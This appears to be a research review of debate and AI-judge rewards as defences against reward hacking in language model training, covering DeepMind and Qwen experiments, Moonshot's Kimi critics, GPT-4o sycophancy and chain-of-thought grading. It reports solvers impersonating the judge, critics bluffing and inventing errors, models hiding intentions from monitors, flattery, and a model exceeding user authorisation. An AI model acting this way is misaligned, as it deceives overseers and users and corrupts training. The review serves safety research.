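In one example, a boss adds nine numbered letters, in order, to the top of a pile during the day, while a secretary types whichever letter is on top. The question is how many typing orders are possible after lunch if the secretary has already typed letter 8. The solver assumed that letter 9 always arrives just after lunch, and got $2^7 = 128$. But the secretary may have typed letter 9 before lunch, or it may arrive later in the afternoon, and the correct answer is 704. The solver also wrote two remarks into its solution, one in the critic's name saying the logic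 was sound and one in the judge's name praising it. The real judge repeated the solver's argument and accepted it.

With debate, the solver didn't develop these habits, though it still took shortcuts and sometimes declared a problem flawed. Part of the difference may come from the baseline's prompts, which told the judge about an opponent who wasn't present and so probably made impersonating that opponent more effective. A developer could also try to filter out passages that impersonate the opponent, and the experiment doesn't show how much debate would improve on a baseline where impersonation didn't work.

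In one of its successes, the critic found a real mathematical error and explained it in fewer than 100 words. The solver had based its answer on the smallest value it thought a certain sum could take. The critic pointed out that, at this value, a cubic equation has only one real root, while the problem requires three positive ones. The judge checked the claim and rejected the solution. In another debate, the critic invented a contradiction in a correct solution about logarithms, but the judge worked through the algebra and dismissed the objection.

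Early in training, the critic often accepted a solution as correct. By the end, the reward for winning had overridden the instruction to be honest, and the critic rarely accepted a solution, even when prompted to confirm correct ones.

### Weaker judges and deceptive prompts

To test a weaker judge, the team turned off the judge's private reasoning and limited its visible response to fewer than 50 words. Its verdicts became less reliable during training under every method, but debate slowed the decline. Adding a rebuttal, in which the solver answered the critic, slowed it further. With the rebuttal, the policy was almost as accurate as when it was trained with the standard judge and debate without a rebuttal. The standard judge didn't benefit from a rebuttal.

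Although debate made a weak judge's rewards more useful, the critic mostly bluffed, making up quotations from the solution or falsely claiming that the solver had misread the problem. It also used bold type and capitals for emphasis. The solver adopted similar tactics in its rebuttals.

In another test, the team told the solver to give a wrong answer and hide the mistake. The policy's accuracy started much lower than without this instruction, but training raised it to about the same peak, whether or not debate was used. With a weakened judge, the team also told the critic to mislead. The critic kept inventing arithmetic errors and the judge's verdicts became worse, but the policy's peak accuracy was again about the same.

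This is a fairly mild test, because it shows only that a reward can override a prompt. The reward favoured right answers enough that the model could win more easily by ignoring the prompt. Deception learned in earlier training might be harder to remove, and Kenton and colleagues left that case for later work.

Two attempts to improve the baseline without a critic failed. The first showed the judge two solutions and rewarded the one it preferred. The policy hacked this judge sooner than the ordinary one, even though a right solution could have exposed the errors in a wrong one, because the judge often preferred solutions for reasons unrelated to correctness. The second required the solver to write short, numbered steps. Accuracy peaked lower than in the baseline and then fell faster.

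### Why hacking generalises

The team found another reason to worry about using judges to provide rewards. A policy trained on known answers earned much higher rewards on its training problems than on new ones. This gap was smaller with a judge's rewards, probably because a trick that fools the judge works on almost any problem, while a mathematical method works on only some.

The results of training on a fifth of the problems support this explanation. The gap grew a lot for the policy trained on known answers, but only a little for the one trained on the judge's verdicts. A policy may therefore learn an exploit from a few vulnerable problems and use it everywhere, so removing most such problems from the training data might not be enough.

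### Limits on the critic

In early runs without a word limit, the critic's outputs grew much longer and it won on almost every problem. The judge tended to side with whoever wrote more. When the critic wins nearly every debate, right and wrong solutions both earn almost no reward, so the solver has little to learn from. Kenton and colleagues therefore limited critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words and deducted reward in proportion to any excess. They think current models will learn to hack the judge unless developers restrict the debaters.

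The three limits gave similar peak accuracies, but 150 words already allowed the critic to become more aggressive and occasionally dominate. A short critique can point to a wrong sign or a missing case, but it may not have room to explain a subtle error in a long argument, where a judge most needs help. The limit also has to suit the judge and the task, and a developer without known answers would struggle to tell whether the critic was winning because the solutions were bad.

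To test whether the critic could do better, the team froze a solver and used true labels to train critics on its solutions in two ways. One critic was rewarded for correctly identifying whether a solution was right, and learned to do this reasonably well. The other was rewarded when the judge reached the correct verdict, and improved only slowly. The policy could evidently learn to recognise errors, but getting the judge to act on them was harder. The judge may have been too noisy to give useful feedback, or too unlikely to revise its initial assessment.

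This limits how much a better critic can achieve. Debate also rewards the critic for arguing against correct solutions, and it may be easier to learn an objection that usually persuades this judge than to learn how to explain the truth to it.

### Slower training as an explanation

The debate runs differed from the baseline in more than the critic. To keep training stable with two players, Kenton and colleagues cut the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, to a quarter, and only half of each batch trained the solver. The three baseline runs differed only in their random seeds, and the appendices report no baseline with either change. Some of debate's apparent protection could therefore come from slower learning. *SimHack* (2026), which presents a tool for predicting when reward hacking begins, found that changing the learning rate shifts the onset.

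By a rough calculation, slower learning alone could have postponed much of the hacking until after the debate runs ended. If the lower learning rate slowed the solver by a factor of four, and sharing the batch slowed it by up to another factor of two, then by the end of a debate run it would have progressed as far as the baseline solver had after 12.5% to 25% of its training. The baseline solver was impersonating the judge or critic in about 90% of its solutions at the 30% mark, which the debate solver would not have reached.

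Other results suggest that slower training isn't the whole explanation. A pure slowdown would stretch the baseline's accuracy curve without raising its peak, but debate's peak was two points higher, although a lower learning rate can sometimes raise the peak too. Debate also held its accuracy from about 40% of the way through training to the end. If a fourfold slowdown explained this, the baseline would have held its peak from 10% to 25% of the way through its training, but Kenton and colleagues say that it hacked the judge quickly. The weakened judge also deteriorated much more in debate than the standard one did, so slow training alone doesn't protect a judge.

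The comparison of rebuttals has a similar problem, because the methods that protected the weakened judge best also trained the solver's first turn least. Solutions made up the whole batch in the baseline, half of it in ordinary debate and a third of it in debate with a rebuttal.

Early runs with a frozen critic did no better than the baseline, which the team takes as evidence that the critic must train alongside the solver. In Arcadia Alignment's best-of-N experiments, by contrast, optimising the critic added nothing measurable. However, there is less need to reduce the learning rate when only the solver is training. If the frozen-critic runs used the normal rate, slower learning could also explain the difference between them and the runs that trained both players.

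Researchers could supply the missing control by training the baseline at a quarter of the learning rate with half the batch size, or by continuing the debate runs for four to eight times as long. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) includes a test of the second kind. Easier training data had slowed reward hacking in a programming task, and to check whether they had stopped too early, the researchers doubled the training from 400 to 800 steps. The hacking rate barely changed, so the easier data had probably reduced hacking rather than delayed it. It seems likely that the critic helped in the debate runs, but the size of its contribution will be unknown until someone runs a similar test there.

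### A critic that misled the judge

The smaller 2026 experiment used problems from the two hardest levels of the MATH benchmark. Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model, was both solver and critic. The judge was either Llama 3.1 8B, a much weaker model, or the Qwen model itself. In the shorter form of debate, the critic responded once to the solution. In the longer form, the solver then replied and the critic responded again. The researchers compared both forms with training on known answers and with training against the judge alone.

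With the Llama judge, training with either form of debate led to higher accuracy than training with the judge alone and lower accuracy than training with known answers, as the researchers had hoped. With the Qwen judge, the methods hardly differed. That judge distinguished right solutions from wrong ones almost perfectly at the start, so a critic could do little to improve its accuracy.

The judge's verdicts got worse at the same time. In the longer debates with the Llama judge, the share of correct verdicts fell sharply after the first 50 steps, mainly because the judge rejected more and more correct solutions. The Qwen judge got worse in the same way, but more slowly. The critic had learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotional language, for example by saying that it fell short of a complete proof. In the longer debates, the critic often began by agreeing with the solution, then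 declared it wrong in its final turn, when the solver could no longer respond.

The solver can keep improving under such a judge because training depends on the difference in reward between right and wrong solutions. Suppose 80% of solutions are right, and the judge at first accepts 90% of right solutions and 40% of wrong ones. After the critic turns harsh, it accepts 40% of right ones and 2% of wrong ones:

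| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's accuracy | 84% | 52% |
| Judge's MCC | 0.50 | 0.32 |
| Average reward for a right solution minus that for a wrong one | 0.50 | 0.38 |

In this invented example, the judge's overall accuracy has fallen to little better than chance, but right solutions still earn far more reward than wrong ones. This is reward hacking by Kenton's definition because the MCC has fallen. But it harms the policy less than the hacking in the baseline, where the judge accepts more wrong answers. If the critic became persuasive enough to defeat right and wrong solutions equally, the solver could no longer learn from the reward.

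The experiment is also weak evidence for debate's benefits. The plotted results came from a single random seed, and the researchers worked harder on the debate prompts than on the prompts for the judge alone. They also didn't test a frozen critic, so the gain may not depend on training the critic.

### Differences between the two experiments

| | Gemini experiment | Qwen experiment |
|---|---|---|
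| Judge | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, with private reasoning | Llama 3.1 8B or the Qwen model |
| Problems | Hard enough that the policy started below about 66% | Easy enough that the policy had nearly mastered them |
| Length of reasoning | Long private reasoning | At most 768 tokens per turn |
| Limit on critiques | 50 to 150 words | 768 tokens, or roughly 550 words |
| Debate runs | Four in the main comparison | One random seed |
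| Policy's accuracy | Higher peak than with the judge alone | Higher than with the judge alone for the Llama judge only |
| Judge's verdicts | Stayed reliable for much longer | Became less reliable |

In both experiments, training through debate produced a more accurate policy than training with a weaker judge working alone. Their results differ on whether the critic makes the judge unreliable.

The word limit is the most plausible reason. Kenton and colleagues saw much the same failure in their early runs, with a more capable policy and judge, until they restricted the critic. But they didn't report those runs in detail, and a word limit may not have prevented the failure with the Llama judge, because when they weakened their own judge, the critic swayed it with short bluffs.

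Kenton and colleagues instead stress that the Qwen policy had little left to learn. They think the other team limited the policy's reasoning to 768 tokens for this reason, to make it err more often. Easy problems may also encourage invented objections. If 90% of solutions are right, a critic that raises only real errors can win at most 10% of debates before a fair judge, so most of its possible gains come from misleading the judge. Short reasoning makes this worse because it gives the critic less opportunity to find real errors.

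The paper on the Qwen experiment attributes the failure mainly to the debate rules. The critic always gains from a rejection, nothing rewards it for honesty, and it has the last word. However, the main debates in the Gemini experiment shared these features, and the judge's verdicts remained reliable. Perhaps these rules make exploitation possible, and the judge's ability and the length of critiques determine whether it happens. A judge that checks objections for itself is harder to mislead, which fits what Elasky and colleagues found with untrained debaters.

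Nobody has varied these factors one at a time. The Qwen experiment also can't test Kenton's main claim, that debate prevents a collapse in accuracy, because accuracy never collapsed when the policy trained against the judge alone.

### Earlier debate training on hidden texts

Debate training first succeeded on a different task, with a different measure. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model to argue about short stories. The judge could read only the passages that the debaters quoted. The researchers assigned one debater the right answer and the other the most tempting wrong one.

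The judge was a version of GPT-4-Turbo fine-tuned on human verdicts from earlier debate studies. Before fine-tuning, it agreed with an unopposed consultant 72% of the time, even though the consultant was right only half the time. The reward for a speech was the judge's confidence in the speaker's side at the end of the debate.

They used a modified form of DPO. Ordinary DPO records only which of two speeches is better. The modified version also takes account of how much better it is, by setting a target probability for preferring speech 0 to speech 1:

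$$P(y_0 \succ y_1) = \sigma\big(\gamma\, r(y_0) - \gamma\, r(y_1)\big)$$

where $r$ is the reward and $\gamma$ a constant. With $\gamma = 10$, for example, rewards of 0.80 and 0.60 give a target of 88%, while rewards of 0.80 and 0.79 give 52%. Training therefore pays little attention to differences that may be noise.

After training, the judge was right 4 percentage points more often when it read debates between two copies of the trained model. Consultants trained to persuade the same judge didn't make it more accurate. But when the judge read two consultants' arguments side by side, one for each answer, it was almost as accurate as with debate. Much of the benefit thus came from seeing a case for both answers rather than from the debaters' replies to each other. Unlike with debate, the judge didn't become more accurate with this method as the consultants became more persuasive.

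Arnesen and colleagues showed that optimising debaters can help a judge who lacks information. Because the researchers assigned the answers, the debaters could learn to argue better but not to choose better answers. Kenton and colleagues asked whether the reward from debate teaches a policy to answer correctly, in a setting where the judge sees everything except the debaters' private reasoning.

### Prover-estimator debate with small models

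Prover-estimator debate should in theory prevent a dishonest debater from winning with obfuscated arguments. Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, were the first to train language models to debate this way. They started with Llama models of 1 billion parameters and later tried 3 and 8 billion. The prover split its answer to a question about a long passage into subclaims, and the estimator judged how probable each one was. When the debate reached a simple enough claim, stronger commercial models decided by majority vote whether it was true.

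The prover trained with GRPO. The estimator trained to minimise the Brier score, $(y-p)^2$, where $p$ is the probability it assigns to a subclaim and $y$ is 1 if the subclaim is true and 0 if it is false. An estimator that assigns 50% to every subclaim scores 0.25, and a perfect one scores 0. In the original protocol, the estimator's reward is instead the opposite of the prover's. Training on the Brier score also requires a trustworthy label for every subclaim, which a developer wouldn't have on tasks that nobody can judge.

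Training met none of the conditions that Guan and Hou took from the theory, and the larger models did no better than the smaller ones. The estimator was supposed to give well-calibrated probabilities, but its accuracy stayed around 60% with no clear trend. The subclaims were supposed to support the main claim, but they drifted away from it and from each other. The prover was supposed to adapt to the estimator's mistakes, but its KL divergence from the starting model stayed almost flat and its average reward was mostly negative. The verdicts on simple claims were supposed to be reliable, but they were noisy, and the rewards were only weakly related to correctness.

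Guan and Hou conclude that the incentives in the theory don't fit the way gradient-based training works, and that the failure isn't just a matter of scale. Their experiment is too small to support this. They updated the prover only once every five iterations, so it had at most 20 updates in the main run of up to 100 iterations and barely changed, which means it can't have learned to exploit the estimator. They also kept the debates shallow and didn't measure obfuscation, the problem the protocol was designed to solve. Their results mainly show that models of this size can't yet split a claim into sensible parts.

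Noisy verdicts could still be a problem for larger models. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) shows mathematically that even slightly unreliable feedback can disproportionately reduce accuracy when a system learns from debates. It also finds that opposed debaters can be worse for learning than cooperating ones. If this carries over to language models, the opposition that makes a critic look for errors may also make training the policy less efficient.

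### Costs and tasks without known answers

Debate training takes more compute than training against a judge alone, because every solution needs a critique and the policy takes more steps to reach its peak performance. Using separate models for the solver and critic would double the memory needed, but if they share one model, learning one role may interfere with learning the other. The method also complicates the software and makes training harder to keep stable.

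Each step of the Qwen experiment used 64 problems with eight debates each and cost about $2.50, or $250 for 100 steps. Comparing four methods with three random seeds each would cost about $3,000 at this scale, and far more with larger models. Neither experiment gave the judge-only baseline the same amount of extra compute, for example to let the judge reason for longer, so they don't show whether a critic is the best use of the money.

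No other group appears to have published a replication of Kenton's result by early October 2026. That month, Carro and colleagues still described the result as the first evidence that debate training reduces reward hacking, and wrote that preventing debaters from exploiting the judge remains an open problem.

No one appears to have published results from training a policy through debate on tasks without known answers. Kenton and colleagues suggest long summaries, open-ended research and value judgements as tasks. A persuasive but false objection may be harder to refute in such tasks than in mathematics, where the judge can often redo a calculation.

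Mathematics may make debate look worse than it is, though. The judge in the Gemini experiment had to decide whether the final answer was right. Flawed reasoning can lead to a correct answer, so when the critic found a flaw, the judge sometimes still had to work out the answer for itself. For a summary or a research plan, the flaw itself is a reason to give a lower score, and a judge only has to confirm that it exists.

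## What developers report from training their own models

Developers already train commercial models on tasks without known answers, and some have described the rewards they use. Anthropic's Constitutional AI was an early example. The Chinese company Moonshot AI has since described in some detail a system in which a model critiques its own outputs.

### A model that ranks its own outputs

Moonshot released Kimi K2, a model with about a trillion parameters, in July 2025. The source of the reward depended on the task:

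| Task | Source of the reward |
|---|---|
| Mathematics and logic | Known answers |
| Programming | Tests that run the code |
| Following detailed instructions | A program for checkable requirements such as length, and an AI judge for the rest |
| Staying faithful to a source | An AI judge trained to find sentences with unsupported claims |
| Creative writing and open-ended questions | K2 itself, acting as critic |

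For the last group, K2 wrote several responses to each prompt, compared them in pairs and ranked them. *Kimi K2.5* (2026), Moonshot's report on the next model, calls this a self-critique rubric reward (a rubric is a set of written criteria). Before reinforcement learning, Moonshot had fine-tuned K2 on public and in-house preference data so it could act as a critic.

Some of the criteria require any response to be clear, relevant and objective. Moonshot's data team wrote others for particular kinds of request. Two rules are meant specifically to prevent reward hacking. A response may not begin by praising the user or the question, and it may not explain why it is good. The second rule targets text that influences the judge without helping the user, such as the remarks that Kenton's baseline solver wrote in the judge's name. Moonshot also added a check for responses that falsely claimed to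 have followed instructions.

A ranking only compares the policy's outputs with each other, so it can't penalize a flaw they all share. A rule against opening praise lowers the rank of responses that break it, but it would not affect the order if every response to a prompt opened with praise.

Moonshot kept updating K2's critic during reinforcement learning, using the results of K2's attempts at problems with checkable answers. This addresses the worry that a judge falls behind an improving policy. It also assumes that learning to judge mathematics and code makes the critic better at judging essays, which is a much bigger step than going from easy to hard mathematics problems.

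Moonshot acknowledges that its criteria may lead the critic to prefer responses that sound confident, because they penalise hedges such as "I might be wrong" and favour a single clear answer. As a result, K2 may overstate its certainty on ambiguous questions. The criteria discouraged two ways of earning reward without doing better work, but sounding confident may have become another.

K2's results don't show whether the critic helped. K2 scored 85.0% on the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, but a much smaller policy scored even higher on that benchmark by deceiving the AI judge. Chatbot Arena provides better evidence. K2 ranked fifth overall there in July 2025, after more than 3,000 votes by people who didn't know which model they were judging. But that ranking reflects everything that went into K2, and Moonshot doesn't appear to have published a comparison with a version trained without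 the critic.

In controlled experiments, policies exploited two judges that resemble K2's critic. Zhou's judge was the same model as the policy, and Kenton's compared pairs of solutions. Unlike K2's critic, neither judge was updated on checkable problems, so the experiments don't show that K2's critic failed in the same way.

### Adding AI judges to checked rewards

Moonshot gave AI judges a larger role in Kimi K2.5, released in early 2026. The judges assess chat responses and the work of agents that code, search, or produce documents and other artifacts. They give graded scores for qualities such as helpfulness, level of detail and appearance. When a task has a checkable result, these scores supplement the reward for getting it right.

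The weights determine how well the checked part of the reward limits exploitation. If a program earns 1 point for passing its tests and up to 0.5 from the judge, a failing program always earns less than a passing one, however well it is presented. If the judge could award up to 2 points, an attractive program that fails could outscore a plain one that passes. Even with the smaller weight, the policy can exploit the judge when choosing between programs that all pass.

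To prevent reward hacking, Moonshot uses several alternative sets of criteria suited to different tasks. A trick that satisfies one set may fail another. But if the same model applies all of them, it may overlook the same fault each time, much as Zhou's panel of three judges accepted many of the same wrong answers.

*Kimi K2.5* includes a comparison for another part of its training, a method for shortening the model's reasoning. The method cut an earlier model's output by 25 to 30% with little effect on performance. Moonshot doesn't seem to have published a similar comparison for the judges or for the use of several sets of criteria, so its reports are good evidence that AI critique is part of the reward in large commercial models, but weak evidence that it makes the reward more robust.

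### User approval and GPT-4o

K2's rule against praise targets a mild form of sycophancy, the tendency to please users at the expense of honesty or their interests. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, because it had made the model too sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the updated model flattered people, but also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

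OpenAI combines many reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows OpenAI's written principles, and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's responses. Other changes concerned the model's memory of past conversations and the use of more recent data.

OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes had each looked beneficial alone but together weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. User ratings probably made this worse, because users sometimes prefer agreeable responses. OpenAI also saw cases in which memory increased sycophancy, but had no evidence that it generally did.

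Changes that are harmless separately can be harmful together. Suppose the primary signal scores an honest answer 0.2 higher than a flattering one, while three new signals each score the flattering answer 0.4 higher and each take 15% of the total weight. With one new signal, the honest answer still earns 0.11 more, and with two it earns 0.02 more. With all three, the flattering answer earns 0.07 more. OpenAI hasn't published its actual weights, and not all of its changes were reward signals.

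The checks before release had the same weakness as the new signal. OpenAI's standard tests of the model's behaviour generally looked good, but none of the tests used to approve a release measured sycophancy. The small share of users who tried the new model seemed to like it, but such trials use the same thumbs ratings, along with direct comparisons and usage patterns, so they couldn't reveal much about a fault that users enjoyed. Lee and colleagues' comparison of human and AI labels has a similar limitation.

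Some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway because results from users were positive, and later called this the wrong decision. The release was complete on Friday 25 April. By Sunday OpenAI had recognised the problem and changed the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about a day.

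Afterwards, OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, and let behavioural problems block a release even if the only evidence was qualitative. In its first, shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight, but it didn't promise to stop using the ratings. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *gpt 4o sycophancy post mortem*, considers any use of thumbs-up data risky because nobody understands all the ways it can go wrong.

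The case is a warning about one kind of direct human feedback, the ratings users give during conversations. Unlike hired labellers, these users aren't comparing answers carefully under instructions. The case doesn't show that AI labels would have been better, since OpenAI doesn't say whether people or AI systems supplied the primary signal. A critic that pointed out flattery might have helped labellers mark it down, but OpenAI didn't report testing one.

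### What AI graders may see

Many current models reason in writing before they answer. This reasoning, called the chain of thought, sometimes reveals that a model intends to cheat, so developers use other models to monitor it. Letting the judge see it would provide more evidence and might lower the judge's false positive rate. But in *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL*, OpenAI says it expects that enough training on rewards that depend on the chain of thought would make that reasoning a less reliable guide to what a model is doing. A policy could get more reward by continuing to cheat but leaving the intention out of its reasoning.

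OpenAI tries to keep the chain of thought out of the reward but has sometimes failed. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* explains that graders, the language models whose scores feed into the reward, had access to the chain of thought during some of the training of recent OpenAI models. According to a secondary account, *OpenAI Just Admitted a Safety Process Went Wrong During Training*, OpenAI disclosed this in May 2026, and GPT-5.4 Thinking was among the affected models. OpenAI found no clear sign that the affected models' reasoning had become harder to monitor, and Redwood mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis.

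OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, gives guidelines for training the company's most capable models. One of them is that automated graders should not be able to see a model's step-by-step reasoning, as The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways* reports. The earlier accidents show that such a policy doesn't guarantee compliance. DeepMind's debate experiment met the same condition, because its judge never saw the debaters' private reasoning.

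Under the guidelines, developers should also avoid rewarding hacks and adjust graders to penalise attempts to exploit the training environment. But a grader can only penalise the exploits it detects. If a policy learns to hide exploits from the grader, a monitor that reads its chain of thought may still find them, unless training has also taught the policy to conceal its intentions there. Developers who leave the chain of thought out of the reward therefore accept a somewhat less accurate grader to preserve a separate check on the policy.

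Another guideline, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家 in *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, is that developers should be able to trace every use of a model that turns out to be misaligned, including its use as a grader, so that they can undo its effects. Such tracing matters more as AI judges supply more of the reward, because one faulty judge could influence every policy it has scored.

OpenAI presented these guidelines as early and likely to change. By November, it said it was requiring stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) adds that the company tests how easily monitors can detect bad behaviour during training and before release.

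### Why the cause usually remains unclear

Unlike small experiments, developers' reports can show that a failure occurs in a large model despite the developer's usual checks. But they rarely show which part of the training caused it. OpenAI, for example, tests many changes to a model separately and then combines them. Testing ten changes separately takes ten training runs, but testing every combination takes 1,024, counting the unchanged model. OpenAI could have repeated the April update without the thumbs ratings to find out how much they contributed, but it didn't report doing so.

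In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal that the model was more deceptive about its own actions than its predecessor and more inclined to go beyond what users had authorised. The newspaper's account, as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, gives no cause. OpenAI hopes to train the same base model further with reinforcement learning. The plan suggests OpenAI thinks later training can fix the problem, but it doesn't show that a reward caused the problem.

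Developers also choose what to publish. OpenAI had a strong reason to explain the GPT-4o failure because the public had already used the model, but the public may never learn of a fault that a developer finds and fixes internally. Counting published failures therefore can't show whether human or AI feedback fails more often, and a company that discloses little may look safer than one that discloses a lot. Even basic facts about training can be missing. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*, part of an index that scores companies on disclosure, marks some items about how OpenAI acquires its data as not disclosed.

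Outside researchers may soon be able to examine some of this evidence directly. In November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations to assess its models and safeguards, as Mowshowitz describes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. One of them, Apollo Research, will have six people inside OpenAI for four months, with access to selected training data, records of changes during training, and copies of models saved at different stages. It plans to publish a report on whether training gave models an incentive to work against their developers. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, even if it is evidence for the report's conclusions, but may not ask it to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable.
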